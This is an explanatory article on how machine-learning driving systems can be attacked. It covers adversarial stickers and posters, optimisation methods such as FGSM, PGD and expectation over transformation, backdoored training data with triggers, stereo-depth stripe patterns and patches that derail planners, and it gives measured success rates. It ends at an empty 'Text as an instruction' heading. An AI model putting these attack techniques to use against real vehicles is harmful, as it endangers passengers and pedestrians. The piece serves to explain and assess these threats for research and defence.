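# Poisoned training data, adversarial inputs and bias in the machine-learning systems that drive cars

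## What does a driverless car learn from data, and where can that go wrong?

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. Programmers wrote part of that software as explicit instructions. The rest consists of machine-learning models, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights by working through examples. To train a model to recognise pedestrians, engineers gather pictures in which somebody has marked the pedestrians, rather than writing down what a pedestrian looks like. Training changes the weights until the model's answers match the marks.

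Learning from examples works well enough that driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. It also makes the car dependent on those examples and on what its sensors later pick up. An attacker can place something by the roadside that a model misreads, or tamper with the training data long before the car is on the road. Even without an attacker, the data can contain too few examples of some kinds of people.

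### Driver assistance and driverless cars

The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, on a scale set by the engineering body SAE. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. Levels 1 and 2 are called "Driver Support Systems", according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*. PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that people using driver support are still driving and must supervise constantly, even with their feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, while people using automated driving are not driving, wherever they sit.

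Driver assistance is automation that a human must watch, and that human may catch its mistakes. A driverless system has no such person in the car. Level 3 falls in between, since someone must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. Waymo, a robotaxi company, operates at Level 4. Its cars need no human ready to take over within the areas and conditions the company designed them for, although remote staff can help a car that runs into trouble.

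### One scene, stage by stage

A car approaches a crossing with a stop sign near a school. A child stands at the kerb, half hidden by a parked van. A chain of software called the driving stack connects the car's sensors to its brakes, and some stages of it rely much more on training than others.

Sensing relies mostly on physics. Cameras record colour, lettering and shape. Lidar times laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar measures distance and speed, more coarsely but in almost any weather. Makers disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla, and 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system.

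Perception turns those signals into a list of objects and their positions, such as a stop sign 20 metres ahead or a pedestrian at the right-hand kerb. Trained models do most of this work. A detector draws a box around each object and attaches a label and a confidence score, and sensor fusion combines the evidence from camera, lidar and radar into one picture. A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next. The tracker is often ordinary programmed mathematics rather than a trained model. A Kalman filter, for example, blends each new measurement with an estimate of the object's expected position, so a sign stays on the list if the detector misses it in a single frame.

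Nobody can write a reliable rule for whether a child will step into the road, so makers train prediction models on recorded traffic, and the models give possible paths for everyone nearby. Planning then chooses the car's own path. Older planners ran a programmed search under written rules, such as stopping at the line and keeping clear of pedestrians, while newer ones learn much of the job from recorded or simulated driving. Finally, control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking, and this step is still mostly programmed. The standard tool is a PID controller, which compares the car's actual speed or position with the intended one and corrects for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

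The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into a crash on January 23, 2026. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) records that a Waymo car with no safety operator struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If that is right, the car's perception worked. The regulator is largely examining its planning, and whether it was cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time before any child ran out.

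### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular driving stack, engineers build each stage separately. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, grant that this makes faults fairly easy to locate, but they describe the interfaces between modules as brittle. Engineers tune a detector for its detection score, which is only weakly related to good planning, and each module discards information when it passes its output to the next. A perception module might pass on "pedestrian, standing still" but not that the pedestrian is a child staring at a ball across the road.

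An end-to-end driving model avoids hand-overs between separate models because engineers train one model as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. Early versions learned by copying human drivers, mapping road images straight to steering commands. When such a model drifts slightly from what a human would have done, it encounters situations that are rare in its training data. Its next output is then worse, and the errors compound.

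The two camps have since moved closer together. Guan and colleagues point out that current end-to-end systems keep plenty of internal structure, including object lists and maps, and train all of it to improve the final plan. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov makes a similar point in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He explains that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, in which error signals pass back through every part of the network, and that a network with several parts can learn that way too. Carmakers are also adopting the approach for ordinary cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) cites Rivian's partnership with Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz's with NVIDIA, as well as plans to bring this kind of advanced driver assistance to passenger cars in 2026.

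Disagreement remains over what should surround the model. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Axios noted that the standard Waymo wants everyone to meet also favours the company with the longest head start.

### Waymo's design as a worked case

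In December 2025, Waymo published a fairly detailed account of its system, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. It describes one large model with three main parts, which the company trains end to end.

The sensor fusion encoder, the fast part of the system, merges camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects with embeddings, strings of numbers that describe each object in a format learned in training. Programmers used to choose the format themselves, recording a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that no such list of variables is enough for good driving. The embedding for a child may well capture the position of the head, arms and legs.

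A vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, works alongside the encoder. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini to interpret unusual situations. In the company's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear, and the model can prompt the car to turn around. In a later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so it uses its own to supply hints. The encoder and the vision-language model both feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path.

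This model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains large "teacher" models and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. The student models drive the car. Distillation is good at passing on skill, but it could presumably pass on a teacher's weaknesses too.

A separate validation layer checks every path before the car follows it. The layer is partly a programmed safeguard, since it tests paths against physical limits and traffic law, but Waymo calls it "AI-based", so some of the checking is learned as well. The 2025 account also indicates that the checks draw on the object list and on signals from the decoder. If so, the layer cannot apply a rule about stop signs when the list contains no stop sign. A stored map, which Waymo treats as one more input, might still supply a permanent sign, but it would not help with a temporary one that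 road workers put up that morning.

Waymo also turns its fleet's driving into training data. Another model, the Critic, searches the fleet's logs and flags poor driving. Software labels the relevant recordings, and Waymo generates better behaviour for those situations, retrains the driving software, tests it in simulation and releases it once it passes the company's safety process. A second training loop runs entirely in simulation, where the driving software learns from rewards and penalties. The simulator that Waymo (2026) announced in February can produce camera and lidar data for events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

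The loop has a mixed record of correcting mistakes. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo's cars drove more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective changes, but on November 5 three of the cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Nobody was hurt. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It matters that three cars made the same mistake at the same place, because cars in a fleet share the same models and therefore the same faults.

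### Three ways to miss a sign or a child

At the same crossing, an attacker could stick a printed pattern on the stop sign that a person would take for graffiti but that stops the detector from reporting a sign. The pattern is an adversarial patch, one form of adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has calculated against a model to make the model get it wrong. The attack changes nothing inside the car. The attacker acts while the car is in use, chooses the place, and can end the attack by peeling the sticker off.

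In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, perhaps months before the car reaches the street. The attacker adds altered pictures to the training set, such as stop signs with a small yellow square on them and the label "speed limit". The trained model recognizes ordinary stop signs but misclassifies any that have the square. This planted fault is called a backdoor, and the square is its trigger. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's weights directly, and notes that backdoor attacks require the attacker to influence both the training data and the later input. Other poisoning has no trigger and makes the model worse, but the attacker can't choose when it fails. Both kinds of fault affect every car that runs the model until the maker finds the problem and retrains it.

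Even if nobody tampers with the sign, the detector might miss the child because most of the pedestrians in its training pictures were adults. This unintended failure is an example of algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in performance between groups of people. One measure of it is the miss rate, the share of people present whom the detector fails to find. The weakness exists from the first day of service, needs no trigger, and affects a whole group rather than a chosen target. NIST defines attacks of the kind described above as "deliberate interference", so its definition excludes bias.

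Poisoning and careless data collection can be hard to tell apart afterwards. Someone who secretly deleted the pictures of children from a training set would be poisoning it, but the resulting model might look exactly like one whose developers had carelessly failed to collect those pictures.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack the attacker can see inside the target model, including its weights, while in a black-box attack they can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks as a worst-case test, with "gray-box" cases in between. An attacker without access to the target can also build a pattern on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on the target too.

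These labels are harder to apply to a driving stack, because an attacker may know one part of it perfectly and the rest not at all. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model that processes camera images but no access to the controller or the programmed rules behind it.

Those other parts matter for what counts as a successful attack. An attack succeeds at the model level if a model's output is wrong, and at the system level if the vehicle as a whole does something it should not, such as running the stop sign. Experiments on system-level success are scarce. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with 9,748 search results and had 21 papers left after filtering by venue and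 relevance.

An attack can fool a car's object detector most of the time without making the car break a traffic rule. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs carrying published attack patterns, filmed them from the road, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car travelling at 25 to 35 mph. The best pattern had an attack success rate of 71% against its detector, but the car never ran the sign with any of the patterns. At 30 mph it needed about 15 metres to brake, and the patterns blocked too few detections just before that point to stop the tracker from registering the sign in time. With one pairing of pattern and detector, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking and the sizes at which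 a sign appears to its camera, and the violation rate rose by around 70%.

Wong and colleagues found a similar split when they tested three research driving programs in a closed loop, meaning a simulation in which each decision changes what the cameras record next. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three programs. The team tried patches meant to steer the car out of its lane on two of them. These patches bent the path that the model proposed, but the car drove on normally because a programmed rule compared the path with the next GPS target and overrode it. When the researchers switched that rule off, the car left its lane in one program but stayed on course in the other, probably because of the PID controller.

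## How does a crafted pattern make a driving model misread a scene?

A computer searches for an adversarial patch's pattern using the same mathematics that trained the model, but it adjusts the picture instead of the model's weights.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. When a model that classifies road signs is shown a stop sign, the loss is near zero if it gives "stop sign" a high score, and large if it gives a high score to something else. An attacker takes the trained model and adjusts one picture until the loss is high.

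Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a constrained optimisation. Call the picture x, its correct label y, the model's weights θ, the loss L and the attacker's change δ. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

max L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in S

where S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In much laboratory work, S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount ε. If the best δ makes the model's answer wrong, x + δ is an adversarial example. Without the constraint the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the stop sign with a tree, and a model that answered "tree" would be right. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer y*, such as "speed limit", minimises L(θ, x + δ, y*) instead.

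### Why tiny changes add up

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a model misread a picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to many tiny changes adding up to a large change in the model's output. For example, a simple model might score a picture for "stop sign" by multiplying each of its 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding the results. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If the model reports a sign for any score above zero, a picture that originally scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer reports a sign.

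Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, because about half raise the score and half lower it. The remainder grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is typically about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The worst-case change is therefore a hundred times as strong as random noise of the same size, and with a million pixels it would be a thousand times as strong. This is why a model can cope well with a grainy camera and still misread a crafted image that looks unaltered.

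Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They used larger changes that still left the digits readable, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but the three researchers argued that such networks come close because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear explanation as "currently generally accepted", but later evidence counts against it. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the explanation held, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, or close to it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found many regions between the two, with more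 boundaries in the attack's direction than in random directions. The arithmetic shows that a large number of inputs is enough to make a simple model vulnerable, but this is probably not the whole reason deep networks are vulnerable.

### Following the gradient

A deep network has no single list of weights from which the attacker could read off the worst direction. It does have a gradient, which gives for each pixel how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training software already computes gradients for the weights and can compute them for the pixels in the same way. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

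x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Each pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. One such step made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered test pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A single step relies on the gradient staying roughly the same along the way. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption by taking many smaller steps of size α and computing the gradient afresh each time:

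xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. (The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final losses for each picture were all close together. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to find a pattern that raises the loss much more than this method does. Their experiments, which used small pictures, support this conclusion but do not prove it.

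Both methods need the target's gradients, so both are white-box attacks.

### What the street adds

An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the camera's picture, but they can put something in front of the camera that covers a small part of the picture and change that part as much as they like. The limit is now on the area changed instead of the size of each change. In the simple model above, changing 200 pixels, or 2% of the picture, by 0.5 each moves the score by the same 1.0.

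The car is also moving. From one frame to the next the pattern grows, tilts and changes brightness, and a pattern that the attacker tuned to one frame may do nothing in the next. The usual remedy is to tune it to many views at once. This method, expectation over transformation, dates from 2018. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, write it as a search for the pattern δ that maximises

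Σₓ Σₜ log p(y* | R(x, δ, t))

R draws the pattern into the scene x at position t, and p is the probability that the model then gives to the attacker's chosen answer y*. The sums run over many scenes and positions. The team also varied brightness and contrast at random during the search so that the pattern would work in real lighting. The selected pattern may not be the best for any single view, but it has to work tolerably in most of them.

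Printing also makes a pattern less effective, because ink cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, printed a pattern for a roadside object and found that it worked less well than in simulation, mainly, they believe, because of the lost colours. Most of the attack's effect came from colour. When the team let the search change only the object's shape, the detector's performance barely dropped.

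### Hiding an object and inventing one

A detector proposes many candidate boxes and reports only those whose confidence score is above a threshold. A hiding attack has to push the score of every box that covers the real object below that threshold, because the detector will still report the object if one box stays above it. Li and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the confidence scores in the area where a vehicle stands. They add a second term that rewards boxes in the wrong place, since a car that the detector puts in the next lane is nearly as useful to an attacker as one it misses.

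An appearing attack needs only one candidate to cross the threshold. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, take the candidates that overlap most with their fake sign and give each a penalty of

(max(0, T − c))²

where T is the threshold and c is the candidate's confidence that it has found the sign. With a threshold of 0.5, a candidate at 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.04, and one at 0.6 adds nothing, so the search puts its effort into the candidates that still fall short. Wang and colleagues reach a similar end by relabelling. They blank out the real vehicles in a picture, add a label for a vehicle where their poster lies, and then use the detector's own training loss. In effect they train the poster the way an engineer would train the detector.

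To hide an object, an attacker usually needs physical access to it, for example to put a patch on a car or a sign. A pattern that makes a detector see a nonexistent object can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. Both kinds of attack have to fool the detector across successive frames. In the 2023 stop-sign simulations, the detector still found the sign often enough for the tracker to keep the car from running it. Wang and colleagues expect a driving system to dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise.

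Some driving models output a position or a distance instead of boxes. The attacker then maximises the error in that number, for example by making the model place a lane line too far to one side.

### From stickers to generated signs

In 2018 a team led by Kevin Eykholt put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and caused a sign classifier to label it as a speed limit sign. A classifier only has to label a sign already cropped from the image, so it is easier to fool than a detector, which must also find the sign. Detectors soon proved vulnerable too. Gupta and Passerone describe ShapeShifter, which used expectation over transformation to alter stop signs so that Faster R-CNN, a well-known detector, consistently reported them as other objects.

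In 2021 Sato and colleagues attacked lane centring, a common form of driver assistance that steers to keep a car in the middle of its lane. They designed a road patch that looked like ordinary dirt and wear. According to Gupta and Passerone, the patch shifted the model's estimate of the lane to the left, so the car steered left.

These early patterns came from changing pixels one at a time, and the results on signs often looked like noise. In November 2025, Ma and colleagues used an image generator that turns a written description into a picture. They adjusted the generator's inputs rather than the pixels, so the patterns looked more like graffiti or a logo. They printed the patterns as posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light.

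On average the detector reported the target sign in 83.3% of the frames. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, while a fake 5 km/h limit worked in over 96% of frames in all three conditions. These tests used printed objects and recorded video, and no car acted on the detector's output. In a simulation of the whole vehicle, the car stopped for the fake sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for patterns from earlier methods, which the detector recognised only at short range, too late to affect the car's decisions. The team also reports success against two production cars.

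Unlike a counterfeit stop sign, the generated images fool the detector but not most people. Of 121 people shown images, 21% thought the generated ones contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. Only 41% thought the generated images were likely to turn up in daily life. That is a higher share than for most earlier patterns, but the images are still noticeable.

### Phantom cars and missing cars

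Many recent camera systems, called bird's-eye-view detectors, merge the pictures from all the car's cameras into one overhead map and look for objects on that map. Posters on the road can make these detectors report vehicles that do not exist.

Wang and colleagues wanted posters that a human driver would overlook. They photographed road surfaces from a drone and trained a generator to produce patterns that resembled those surfaces and triggered the detector. To test the posters digitally, they drew car-sized ones into 1,000 frames from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, at two places in each frame, 7 to 10 metres from the car. A phantom vehicle appeared within 2 metres of the poster in 37.3% to 62.6% of attempts, depending on which of six detectors they attacked. Posters of random noise produced one in 1.4% to 8.0% of attempts. An ordinary photograph of a car, laid flat on the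 road, did so in 45.1% of attempts against one detector, so part of the weakness has little to do with optimising the pattern.

The higher figures also assume that the attacker knows the scene in advance, because the search tuned each poster to the same scene in which the team tested it. When the team used a poster straight from the generator, without that tuning, success against one detector dropped from 62.6% to 23.4%. An attacker who prints a poster in advance for a street with changing traffic would probably have a success rate between those two.

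For the physical test, the team printed one poster and trained a new detector for their own camera. The phantom vehicle appeared in 49.4% of attempts in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Wrinkling the poster (40.2%) or covering part of it (43.8%) lowered the rate less than shade did. Light and colour seem to matter more than damage, which fits what Li and colleagues found about ink. The team did not test rain or darkness and expected the posters to do poorly in both. Making the poster blend into the road left it much less effective in the digital test than an older design, which scored 82.6% to 92.7% but had a vivid abstract pattern that was easy for a person to spot.

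Li and colleagues did the opposite, designing an object that stands beside a vehicle, without touching it, and makes the detector miss or misplace the vehicle. Because any object blocks part of the view, they used a plain grey cylinder in the same spot as a control. Depending on the model, the crafted object made the detector lose 45.4%, 43.8% or 24.5% of the vehicles it found next to the grey cylinder.

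Those results come from digital scenes with up to 15 of the objects placed next to the vehicles. In a separate test with the objects at random places in full view, one object made the detector lose 17.5% of vehicles and ten made it lose 79.3%, but people would probably notice ten painted cylinders on one street.

In a more modest physical test, the team printed a pattern on a cylinder, stood it near parked vehicles, and photographed the scene with one camera on a tripod, which they turned through six directions to imitate a car's surround view. In their pictures, the model's boxes shifted, and it detected a second car that did not exist and identified the cylinder as two pedestrians. The pictures show that the effect can survive printing, but not how often it does, and neither the camera nor the vehicles were moving.

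Li and colleagues suggest that an object next to a car can affect whether the model finds the car because the model relies on learned associations about which things occur together. Their evidence is that some of the optimised surfaces came to resemble pedestrians and traffic cones. They think gaps in the training data may be to blame. If they are right, the attack exploits a weakness that could also cause mistakes in unusual scenes when there is no attack.

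### Why patterns carry over to other models

An attacker who lacks the target's weights has to craft the change on another model and rely on it transferring to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that their linear account explained why this often works, and the simple model shows how it could. Suppose a second model's weights are the same size as the first's but have the same sign on only 60% of the pixels. The attacker's change then pushes the second model's score in the intended direction on 6,000 pixels and in the opposite direction on 4,000. The net effect is 2,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2, which is a fifth of the original effect but still twenty times what random noise typically achieves. Two models that learned the same task from similar pictures may well agree that much.

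In recent experiments, attacks also transferred best between closely related models. Road posters that Wang and colleagues made against one detector produced phantoms 25.5% of the time on another that shared its image-processing network, and 10.5% of the time on a version with a different network. Between families of detectors that build the overhead map in different ways, the rate fell as low as 2.4%, only slightly above the false-match rate of about 1% without a poster.

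Li and colleagues found the same with their cylinders. They scored detectors by mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. One detector, BEVFormer, scored 0.340 with the grey cylinders in the scene, 0.165 with cylinders made to fool it, and 0.283 with cylinders made to fool BEVDet, which works differently. The BEVDet cylinders lowered the score of BEVDet4D, a close relative of BEVDet, almost as much as cylinders made to fool BEVDet4D itself.

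The way the attacker builds the pattern also affects how many detectors it fools. Ma and colleagues compared eight sign detectors on 1,000 simulated scenes. An older pattern, tuned pixel by pixel against one detector, fooled that detector in 98.6% of scenes but each of the others in at most 20.4%, apparently because tuning single pixels exploits quirks of one model. The generated signs fooled each of the eight detectors in 42% to 100% of scenes.

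In a further experiment, the team had the generator leave out one feature of a stop sign at a time. People struggled most without the lettering, when only 19% of them still recognised a stop sign, but the detector still reported one in 82% of those images. Its rate was lower without the shape (62%) or the colour (69%). A pattern that keeps a sign's outline and its red may therefore work on any detector that learned from stop signs, although the team says the causes of transfer "remain poorly understood". Transfer rates also depend heavily on the test. The detector that reported the generated stop sign in only 42% of the simulated scenes did so in 99% of frames when the team filmed the poster head-on in sunshine.

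### Stripes and stereo depth

Models that estimate distance can share a weakness for a different reason, which lies in the geometry of the task. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them, and the distance follows from

distance = focal length × lens separation ÷ shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.3 metres apart, a point 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. Now suppose the surface carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. The software can match a stripe to the correct one, or to its neighbour on either side. The three candidate shifts are 20, 30 and 40 pixels, and they correspond to 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) puts the ambiguity as

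C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the mismatch between pixel x in one picture and the pixel d places over in the other, s is the length of the repeat and n is any whole number. The software picks the shift with the smallest mismatch, and a regular pattern offers several that are about equally good.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described tests of several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and trained models, all of which had this weakness. Sara Rampazzi's team worked in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled test site. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, the perception system placed part of that car closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. The university gave no success rates or speeds, so it is hard to judge how reliably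 this would happen in traffic. Rampazzi pointed out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same error without an attacker.

A small patch of repeated stripes may not fool the model. When *DepthVanish* tested plain repetition on a patch 7 metres away, the model estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. A small patch leaves plenty of unambiguous surroundings for the model to use, so the attacker needs a more deliberate design. The Florida team says a small pattern can suffice if it is in the right place.

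*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested physical patches using a small robotic vehicle with stereo cameras mounted at the height of a typical SUV. The vehicle drove from 10 metres to 2 metres away, recording about 144 pairs of pictures per run. It had no lidar to measure the true distance, so the researchers used an estimate from the stereo pictures as their reference.

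Other attacks on depth estimation aim to make an obstacle disappear. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with a texture so that stereo software merges the object into the background. The paper reports that these errors led to missed obstacles and faulty paths in the rest of a driving stack. Its tests used simulation and recordings from real stereo cameras. Single-camera systems are vulnerable to the same kind of attack because they infer distance from learned visual cues. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks Against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng et al. put printed textures on physical vehicle models and caused depth errors of more than 10 metres.

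The pattern can be on the camera instead of in the scene. Earlier researchers put stickers or extra optics on the camera, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied how physical imperfections such as scratches on a lens can shift depth estimates. An attacker needs physical access to the car to tamper with the camera, but the fault then stays with the car wherever it goes.

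## What changes when one model plans the drive or reads text?

A detector's mistake may have no effect on where the car goes, for example when it reports a phantom vehicle in a lane the car was never going to use. But in an end-to-end driving model, gradients run from the planned path back to the camera's pixels, so an attacker can search directly for a picture that produces a bad path.

Wong and colleagues built their stopping and steering patches this way. The driving programs they attacked plan a path as a list of waypoints, which are positions measured from where the car is now. To stop the car, the team searched for the patch that minimises

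Σᵢ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the i-th waypoint. The sum is smallest when every waypoint lies at the car's present position, which amounts to a plan to stay put. For the steering patches, they minimised the gap between the planned speed and a speed of their choice, plus the gap between the planned direction and a direction of their choice. Neither formula contains an object or a label, so the patch can work without hiding anything in particular.

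*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested steering attacks on a physical vehicle, using a phone screen to display the patches. The researchers programmed the vehicle to go straight, then switched between patches designed to send it left, straight on or right. The steering followed the patches through the whole sequence in both places they tried. Without the patches, the average steering angle stayed within 1.5 degrees of straight ahead. The test shows that an attacker can choose the direction, but it doesn't show how far away the attack would work, because a phone has to be close to a camera to fill much of its view.

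### Making an unsafe path win

Many recent planners choose a path from a list of candidates. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked that choice with a method called DERAIL. They tested it on four research planners, DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. In all four, an image network turns the camera pictures into an overhead map of the scene. A learned component called the scoring head then uses the map to score each path in a fixed list, which has 20 paths in DiffusionDrive and between 4,096 and 16,384 in the GTRS versions. The planner outputs the highest-scoring path.

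None of the four planners has a separate check on the path it chooses, such as the path-checking layer that Waymo describes. Two of the GTRS versions estimate the risk of a collision and of leaving the road, but those estimates are also learned and rely on the same overhead map, so an attacker who corrupts the map can corrupt them too.

The candidates often have nearly equal scores. Suppose that a path that keeps to the lane scores 2.1 and one that ends 2 metres to the left scores 2.0. If the attacker shifts the difference by slightly more than 0.1, the planned endpoint jumps 2 metres. The jump also makes the search harder, because the planner's choice does not change at all until the scores cross, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. During the search, Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with a weighted average of all the candidates:

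τ̂ = Σᵥ softmax(β · ℓᵥ) τᵥ

Here τᵥ is a candidate path and ℓᵥ is its score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the highest score dominates. With β = 1, the two paths in the example get weights of about 0.525 and 0.475, so the averaged endpoint is 0.95 metres to the left. Any change that narrows the gap between the scores moves the average a little further left, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. To measure the results, the team had the planner go back to picking the path with the highest score.

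The loss that the attacker maximises has three terms. With xₜ as the planned distance forward and yₜ as the distance sideways at step t of T, the first term is

(1/T) Σₜ xₜ − γ Σₜ |yₜ|

where γ sets how heavily sideways movement counts. The term grows when the path goes further forward and swerves less, as it does when a car keeps going towards a vehicle that it should slow down for or steer around. The second term rewards sideways drift, which can take the car off the road, and the third rewards short, uneven steps, which amount to abrupt braking. All three use only the planner's own path, so the attacker does not need to know where the other vehicles are. The terms partly conflict, and the first contributes most to collisions. In a separate test, dropping it cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 63% to 41%, while dropping the braking term raised the rate for three of the four planners.

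Bouzidi and colleagues ran their main tests on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. It moves a simulated car along the planned path and records, among other things, how often the car causes a collision. The planner makes only one plan, whereas in a closed-loop test it would plan again based on the result. A collision therefore means that the car would have crashed if it had followed that one plan.

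| Planner | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, altered pixels | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, crafted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

(The rates without an attack differ because the patch tests used only scenes with a vehicle close ahead.)

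The pixel attack changed only the front camera's image, and it changed no pixel by more than about 3% of its range. Another attack with the same limit, which scrambled the image network's output as much as possible, left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0%, whereas DERAIL raised it to 38.4%. This is good evidence that an attack can damage perception without altering the path, and that the attacker's choice of goal matters as much as the size of the change.

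However, an attacker needs access to the camera feed to alter pixels, and with that access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. A patch is the more realistic threat, but the patches had much less effect. The patch added only 1.4 percentage points on GTRS-DP, the planner that crashed most often under the pixel attack.

Even these patch figures come from test conditions that favour the attacker. The team pasted the patches into the pictures digitally, on the nearest vehicle ahead, without ever printing one, and tuned each patch on the same recorded drive that they used to test it. The headline attack success rate is less informative than the collision rate because it counts any fall in the driving score as a success. Patches of random noise succeeded in 42% to 55% of scenes by that measure.

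Pixel changes computed for one planner had almost no effect on planners from the other family. They had a modest effect on other planners in the GTRS family, which share an image network. An attacker would probably need the target planner or a closely related one.

### Text as an instruction

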